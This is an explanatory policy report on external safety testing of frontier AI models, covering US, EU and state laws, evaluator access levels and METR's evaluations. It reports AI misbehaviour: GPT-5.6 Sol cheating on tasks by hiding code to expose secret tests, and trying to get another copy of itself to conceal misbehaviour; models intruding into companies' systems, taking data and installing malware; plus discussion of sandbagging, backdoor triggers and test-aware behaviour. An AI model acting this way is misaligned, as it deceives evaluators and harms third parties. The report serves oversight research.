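Secrecy makes most sense for the test questions. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train models on them, perhaps by accident as copies spread online, and a high score would be weaker evidence of hacking ability. Foreign governments might also learn from the tasks which systems American experts consider easy to break into. Developers want confidentiality too, because a leaked result could help a competitor or help criminals choose a model. Without that protection, developers might not volunteer unreleased models, so the order requires safeguards for confidentiality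 and intellectual property.

These reasons apply less well to the framework. Rules on who is eligible for early access, how long a review takes and how the government protects its copy of a model would be of little help to a hacker but very useful to a company that was not invited to the August meeting. Smaller developers complained about being left out, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and Stan argues that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. A developer that knows roughly where the threshold lies can plan its launch around a month of review, while one that does not may learn late that the government wants to see its model before release.

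Speed is the main argument for bringing the centre closer to the White House. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, passing results between departments delays repairs. ABC News reported that some people also expect a centre nearer to the president to have more influence and perhaps a larger budget.

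Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or play down findings to suit the AI industry. The concern is stronger because the office of the national cyber director is now involved in so many of the relevant decisions. The director helps manage the centre and advises on which models are covered. The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute before American tests, and it refused to release the framework documents. This does not prove that anyone has changed a result, but people outside the government cannot check while the centre publishes nothing about leading models.

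The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the NSA. Under the order, the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already work under government contracts.

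This proposal would make the tests more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. The proposal would improve the chance of finding a technical error, but the process is classified, so the public would still see no results. The federation also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would make more information public at little risk. A hospital network or power company could then find out how to qualify for early access.

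## Laws that require developers to inform governments or admit evaluators

The British and American testing agreements last only as long as the developer, and sometimes the White House, consents to them, while a legal duty is harder to withdraw. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most capable models, though parts of these laws had not yet taken effect. Most of the provisions require developers to send documents to officials or publish them, and only the EU can demand access to a model.

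### Informing, reporting and admitting

Suppose a developer trains a model that is unusually good at breaking into banks' computers. A duty to inform requires the developer to tell a government what its own tests found and how it plans to limit the danger. A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong, such as the model attacking a real bank. A duty to admit evaluators requires the developer to let outsiders run the model and assess it independently.

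A company can meet the duties to inform and to report with documents that its own staff write. If its tests missed a model's hacking ability, officials will receive an honest but wrong report that the model is harmless. They can discover the mistake before an attack only if someone outside the company tests the model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The notice may therefore arrive during training, though the requirement depends on the amount of computing rather than the model's capabilities.

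Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act lets developers do the testing themselves. Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to ask for a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge a developer's conduct without reliable information about its models.

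### The Commission's power to test a model

The European Commission can test a model itself. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The current wording, in the Commission's *Article 92*, allows an evaluation when a developer has not supplied enough information to show whether it is complying. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

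The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can ask for, including an API, the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for the same access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, so a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for a proper test.

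The Commission can order the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's testers' work where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. A developer that keeps these logs could learn the testers' questions and train later models on them. None of the published British or American terms includes this protection.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership or staff, and any contract with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, since even METR signs NDAs with developers. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the effect depends largely on how strictly the Commission applies the rule.

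The Commission can also keep a model off the EU market, which neither the UK AISI nor the US centre can do in its own country. In urgent cases it can do so before opening formal proceedings, but only if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer that refuses access to a model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

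Article 92 lets the AI Office investigate models but does not require routine testing before each launch. Unless the AI Office has grounds to open an evaluation, a developer can comply with the Act without letting any outsider run its model.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's provisions for routine outside testing are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, the safety and security chapter concerns only the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still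 comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers that sign the code send the AI Office a model report. It describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and includes available reports from external evaluators. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later, so the office may not receive the full report until three weeks after customers start using the model.

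Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of what evaluators should be able to use, including the chain of thought, the model's activations (the numbers that pass through its network as it works) and the versions with the fewest safety measures. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and proposes three levels of access to fill the gap.

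A signatory does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. This exemption saves weeks of work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison itself, partly from benchmark scores, so outsiders might not notice a new danger that the benchmarks do not measure. The Code also excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, such as a public call for candidates. That could happen quite often, since few organisations can do this work and developers now release models every few weeks.

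Signatories also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they have two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms. They must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, which would help anyone investigating a model long after its release.

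### California's SB 53

California was the first US state to pass a law of this kind. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on "large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover models that reach the same abilities with less computing, and such models become more likely as training methods improve. A state department must review the definition every year from 2027.

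*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess these risks. When developers release a new model, they must also publish a report that states how far external evaluators were involved, though they could truthfully report that none were.

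The law at least does not discourage early testing, because giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it. A developer can therefore give METR access to a model without having to publish its own report early.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer may use a powerful model in its own research for months before the public hears of it. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers submit these summaries through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law.

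This gives the state limited information. It receives a summary instead of the full assessment, and the law sets no minimum for what the summary must contain. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. The law gives officials no right to inspect the model, so they rely largely on its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

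Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

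The incidents that came to light in July 2026 show how much this leaves out. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found that its own models had got into three companies' systems months earlier, because a contractor had put a test environment online by mistake. The models took data from one company and installed malware at another. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. California's law probably would not have required disclosure, since nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale the law describes. The deception clause might have covered OpenAI's case, but only if the models had deceived the company and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

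Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. The state attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. SB 53 protects whistleblowing employees who work on these risks, but it does not mention outside evaluators, who may know just as much and be under an NDA. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

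### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's closely. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. They must send the same summaries about internal use as in California, but need the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

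A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. It might use this power to ask for details of a model before release. But the power concerns information, so the office probably could not use it to make a developer hand over the model for testing.

### Illinois's annual audits

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect at the start of 2027. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure.

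The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. For example, if a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test each new model, the auditor could ask for the biologists' reports and find out whether the company had skipped the tests or ignored a warning. The company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies.

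The act does not mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that running the model is reasonably necessary, but the rules about notes and copies suggest that legislators were thinking of documents. From documents alone, an auditor can confirm that the biology tests took place and judge their design, but cannot repeat them to check the results.

The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. It is unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR receives from several developers, would count as a financial interest. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. It also writes much of the standard it is audited against, because the law leaves the framework's details to the company. This gives the company a reason to make vague promises, which are easier to keep than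 demanding ones.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks for the full report, the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The auditor may therefore know more about a violation than the attorney general, the only one who can sue over it.

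### The duties compared

The table sets out the main duties under the EU and state laws, along with the voluntary ones in the EU Code.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When | Maximum penalty | Model access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notify that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Developer of the model | Commission | Within two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
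| EU: report serious incidents | Developers of systemic-risk models | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% or €15 million | No |
| EU: open a model to official evaluation | Developer that receives a request | Commission or its experts | By the deadline in the request | 3% or €15 million | Yes |
| EU Code: send a model report | Signatories | AI Office | By release, with up to 15 more business days for the full version | None under the Code itself | No |
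| EU Code: arrange external evaluation | Signatories, with exceptions | Independent evaluators | Before release | None under the Code itself | Yes |
| California, New York, Illinois: publish a report on a new model | Frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | The public | By release | $1 million; in New York and Illinois, $3 million for repeats | No |
| California, New York, Illinois: summarise risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | State agency | Every three months unless another schedule applies | $1 million; in New York and Illinois, $3 million for repeats | No |
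| California: report critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in danger | $1 million | No |
| New York, Illinois: report critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | State agency; in Illinois, also the attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | No |
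| Illinois: undergo an audit | Large frontier developers | Independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Not mentioned |

The state fines in the table apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but they do not face these fines if they fail to do so.

### No required briefing before release

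No law in the EU, Britain or the United States requires a developer to brief the government on what a new model can do before releasing it. The three state laws let a company publish its report on the day of release, so officials may first see it when the public does. A summary about internal use might reveal an unreleased model sooner, but only if the developer had already assessed the model and the next summary was due before launch. In the EU, the early notice covers computing power, and the model report is due at release. Executive Order 14409 asks US developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models, but the arrangement is voluntary, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

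Britain was able to warn companies about Mythos 5 before its launch because Anthropic had chosen to share the model. If Anthropic had done only what these laws require, officials might not have learned of the model's hacking ability until the day attackers could start using it.

A mandatory briefing would have drawbacks. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so an early briefing could be out of date by release, while a late one would leave little time to patch vulnerable software. More officials would also know commercial secrets and weaknesses that criminals could exploit. These are reasons to limit who attends and to require an update when the model changes, but not to leave governments without any warning.

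### Proposals in the United States

OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Others want Congress to go further by passing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create licensed "independent verification organizations". Freedman and Hadfield describe these as technical experts outside the AI companies who would evaluate whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Unlike an Illinois auditor, who could pass a company for keeping weak promises, a verifier would have to judge whether the promises were good enough.

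Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, support the bill. They expect it to create a market for verification that groups such as METR, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms could join. Insurers could then use the results to price the risks of frontier AI. But if developers could choose their verifiers, verifiers would have a reason to be lenient. Licences would help only if the government were willing to revoke them. Freedman and Hadfield do not explain how much access to a model a verifier would get. Without enough access, a verifier would have to trust the developer's own test results.

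Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would apply to internal use, which rules tied to a public release do not cover. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

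David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). There is some reason to suspect this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and established companies can more easily afford lawyers, safety staff and a delay of several months than a challenger can. If the established companies also helped write the tests, they could favour ones that their own models already pass.

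But a company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad, and parts of this plan would restrict the leading developers most, because they are the most likely to have a much stronger model ready to help build the next one. The state laws already exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties, and a federal law could do the same. Congress could further reduce the risk of regulatory capture by having a public body assign the evaluators and by publishing the thresholds that trigger a review, which the White House has classified in its own framework.

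## Which version of the model evaluators can test, and how deeply

A developer that agrees to outside testing usually chooses which version of the model the evaluator gets and what the evaluator can do with it. Researchers classify access by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the responses, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds limited internal information or control, such as the probability of each word or the ability to train the model further. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal calculations.

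### Checkpoints and ordinary accounts

An evaluator ideally tests the final checkpoint to find out how dangerous a release will be, but that checkpoint may not exist until shortly before launch. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It had tested a snapshot that it later called "Model 3 Early". If a developer keeps training a model after the test, the public may get a stronger model than the one the evaluator tested, as happened with GPT-4.

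An evaluator can test several early checkpoints from the same training run to see when a dangerous ability appeared and how fast it is growing, while the developer still has time to act. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a great deal during a test of 20 business days. To account for this, an evaluator could study an early checkpoint at length and then repeat a few important tests on the final one.

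With an ordinary customer account, evaluators can test only what a member of the public can do with the product today. Filters and account bans get in the way of testing, and limits on the number of requests may prevent enough runs for a statistically sound result.

### How refusals hide ability

A model that could complete 60 percent of a set of dangerous tasks but complies with only 10 percent of requests would score about 6 percent (0.6 × 0.1), assuming its refusals are unrelated to how hard the tasks are. A much weaker model that complies with every request but can do only 6 percent of the tasks would get the same score. A jailbreak that worked every time would raise the stronger model's score to 60 percent and leave the weaker model's unchanged.

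The evaluator could count the refusals and score only the tasks the model attempted. In a set of 100 tasks, that would leave about ten attempts and six successes, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent. The attempted tasks may also be the mildest ones. Some refusals are hard to count, because a model can give a vague or deliberately poor answer without openly declining.

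A helpful-only version removes most of this uncertainty. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, the fully trained model refused the tasks. The helpful-only version attempted them and fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need, which the refusals alone could not have shown. In the same kind of test, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic ran these tests itself, and an outsider would need the same versions to check them.

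Evaluators may also need the developer to switch off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and replies, because these can block answers that a helpful-only model would otherwise give. But evaluators still need the ordinary version, with its classifiers on, to judge how well the safeguards work.

### Reading the chain of thought

When a model fails a task, its final answer often doesn't show why. The model may have lacked the knowledge, misread the instructions, or withheld an answer it could have given. The raw chain of thought can help an evaluator tell these apart. It can also include a plan to deceive someone or a remark that the task may be a test, and a summary of the reasoning might leave these out.

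In its alignment tests of November 2025, the UK AISI could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute would therefore have been less likely to notice if GPT-5 had behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

The chain of thought is still imperfect evidence. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. An evaluator who can read the reasoning therefore also needs to know how the developer trained the model.

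### Output probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Evaluators usually work with logarithms, which they can add:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

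These probabilities help an evaluator find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a working recipe for a poison once in every 10,000 replies. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 99 percent chance of never seeing it, but a million requests from the public would produce about 100 recipes. With the probabilities, the evaluator could take a known recipe and calculate how likely the model is to write it. The true chance of getting that recipe in some form would be at least this high, because the model could word it in many ways. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability also depends on that reasoning, so the evaluator would still need to sample several chains of thought.

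Fine-tuning lets evaluators test what the model could do if a determined user, or a thief with a copy of the weights, trained it a little further. It can bring out abilities that the model does not show in response to prompts. Charnock and colleagues argue that it gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do. Without it, an evaluator may conclude that a model is weak when the prompts were poor, a possibility ARC Evals could not rule out with GPT-4. Fine-tuning matters most when users can do it too, either because the developer has published the weights or because it sells fine-tuning as a service.

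But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. If an evaluator trains a model on laboratory protocols and the model then answers questions about them, it may have learned the answers from that training. Testing the model on different material reduces this problem.

### Activations, gradients and weights

A model might do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If its chain of thought shows no sign of this, an evaluator with black-box access may be unable to tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability. The model's activations could provide further evidence. Researchers record them while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise the difference, and then run it on the activations from new answers. A probe can raise false alarms. For example, if the dishonest answers it learned from were longer than the honest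 ones, it may flag long honest answers.

Gradients measure how much a small change in an input or a weight would alter the model's output. An evaluator with gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt will help defeat the safeguards, instead of relying on trial and error. An evaluator with white-box access can also alter activations directly. According to Charnock and colleagues, such attacks can uncover dangerous abilities that testers working only with prompts miss.

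An evaluator with a copy of the weights can do all of this on its own computers, for as long as it likes, without the developer seeing the questions. It can also repeat a test after the developer withdraws the model. Anyone can do this with the DeepSeek and Qwen models whose weights are public. An evaluator using a closed model through an API loses access when the developer ends it, and may not notice if the developer replaces the model during the test.

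### The argument over black-box testing

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous AI audit. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, build on that argument. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input).

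Suppose someone has trained a model to insert a security flaw into the code it writes whenever a prompt contains a certain four-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and an evaluator who tried a million a second would need about 317 years to try them all. An evaluator with white-box access might find signs of the backdoor inside the model without guessing the phrase.

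Black-box testing is much better at proving that a model can do something than that it cannot. The UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was good at simulated cyberattacks by watching it carry them out, without needing its activations. That evidence is enough to justify warning a bank. But if a developer wants to justify releasing a model because evaluators found no dangerous abilities, the evaluators have to rule out hidden ones, and the case for deeper access becomes much stronger.

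Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried them on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues, so nobody knows how much they would add when evaluators test a frontier system under a deadline.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, which cover the model, the information supplied with it and the time allowed. They match each level to a phrase that the EU Code of Practice uses to explain "appropriate" access.

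| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought and the option to switch off filters | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients, full access to filters and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines |
| Information | Minimal, but more detailed on safeguards | Substantial | Comprehensive |
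| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

AL1 would give evaluators much more access than an ordinary API account. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only versions and the chain of thought because the Code already requires signatories to provide them to outside evaluators who monitor a model after release. They reason that providing them before release carries similar risks and costs.

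They match AL2 to the state of the art because companies have already provided parts of it. OpenAI, for example, has let users fine-tune models on custom data and see output probabilities. The researchers also think developers can clearly provide AL2, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. But providing all of these features for an unreleased model in the weeks before launch is harder than providing each one to someone at some point. AL3 is more experimental than AL2.

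The match with the Code is the researchers' interpretation, and the European Commission could read the Code differently. The Code also ties the standard partly to what companies already do. If no developer offers white-box access, each can argue that such access goes beyond the state of the art, so the standard may never rise.

Each level also combines several terms of access, and real arrangements may not match any single level. For example, a developer might allow fine-tuning but give the evaluator only a week. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies can mix levels, so a list of what the evaluator received is more informative than a label such as "AL2".

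### What METR could test in GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. This covered much of the model access in AL1. METR does not list output probabilities, fine-tuning or activations among what it received.

METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model's cheating made this very difficult. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same basic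 agent software.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. White-box access might not have produced a better one, because the main problem was with the tasks and how the model approached them. Fine-tuning might have helped if METR could have trained the model to stop cheating and then rerun the tasks.

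METR still reached a conclusion, relying partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research and development (R&D).

METR knew from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI had shared that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. This partly reassured METR, because if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably detect worse ones too. But a later model that showed fewer faults might be either better behaved or better at hiding them. METR wrote that a traditional test before release cannot determine which, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". Even a copy of the weights would not be enough, since an evaluator would also need to examine how the company monitors and trains its models.

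### What METR could test in Claude models

Earlier that month, a shortage of hard tasks had also limited METR's testing of Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks through the API, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. Deeper access to the model would not have supplied those tasks. Based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

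By September, METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. METR (2026) had API access to Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for ten business days, but used its own tests mainly to complement what Anthropic provided. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the company Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested the model before its release on 22 September. METR (2026) again had API access for ten business days, half the minimum for AL1, and used five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess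 the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

Tasks like these can show how good a model is at research, but the model's effect on a company's progress also depends on how staff use it, how much computing power they have and what else slows them down. An evaluator cannot see any of that through an API. Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". However, findings from a short test could be consistent with a wide range of development speeds.

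Six weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. According to the commentator Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict Anthropic's statement about Opus 5.5, because AI's own contribution could be less than a doubling. But METR's estimate drew on training metrics, computing budgets, scores for internal models and staff interviews, which no form of access to Opus 5.5 alone would have provided.

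### Why developers limit access

Developers have commercial and security reasons to withhold deeper access. Competitors could use output probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and criminals could use a leaked record of how evaluators defeated its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. According to METR, Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's October assessment, describing them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

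Deeper access also takes up employees' time, because they have to build the interfaces, answer the evaluator's questions and supervise the work, often just before a launch. A developer may also fear embarrassment if the evaluator finds something alarming, but the chance of such a finding is a reason for the public to want the test.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, staff screening and a dedicated contact person. The comparison with other industries works better for confidential documents than for weights, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights.

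### Deeper testing without a copy of the weights

Several proposals would let evaluators examine a model while its weights stay under the developer's control. The simplest is a more powerful API, often called structured access. An evaluator could upload a training file, fine-tune a copy of the model on the developer's servers, and test it there. The same API could run a probe on the model's activations and return only the result. It could also give the probability of one answer while withholding the full list of scores, which could help someone reconstruct the model's design.

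An API does little to protect the evaluator's questions, since the developer could read them as they arrive. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even its owner cannot look into, could protect both the model and the questions. The developer would load the model, the evaluator would load the test, and only the agreed results would come out. AVERI's 2026 test of Gemini showed that an evaluator can keep its questions from a developer without seeing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

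Evaluators could also work on the developer's premises, using its machines under supervision. This needs no new technology and could allow white-box tests, but the developer would control the building and equipment and might be able to watch the evaluators' work.

An evaluator using any of these methods also needs to know that the model on the developer's servers is the one customers will get. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might eventually help. A developer could use one to prove that a particular set of weights produced the test results, and later that the same weights were generating customers' responses, while keeping the weights secret.

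## What developers tell evaluators about their models and practices

Even an evaluator with deep access to a model has to ask the developer how it trained the model, what went wrong during training and what its staff use the model for. Developers answer in capability briefings, which range from a few written replies to a long private report. Frontier AI laws mostly require developers to inform officials or the public, so a private evaluator such as METR gets briefings by agreement with the developer.

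### Facts that test scores leave out

Suppose a model solves 50 of an evaluator's 100 programming problems. If the developer had trained it on close copies of 30 of them and it solved all 30, it solved only 20 of the 70 problems that were new to it, or 29 percent. An evaluator who didn't know this would overestimate the model's ability. Underestimating it is more dangerous. The developer's own engineers may have better tools and prompts than the evaluator, and may already have seen the same model solve 80 problems.

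A developer also knows whether it penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, and it knows about failures that a short test would probably miss. For instance, OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Developers also miss some failures themselves. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month "classifier gap" that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If an evaluator had asked about the classifiers during those months, Anthropic would probably have given a sincere but wrong answer.

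The danger from a model also depends on how its developer uses it, which test scores don't reflect. A model that writes most of a company's training code with little human review has more chances to cause harm than the same model answering questions from staff.

### The assurance checklist

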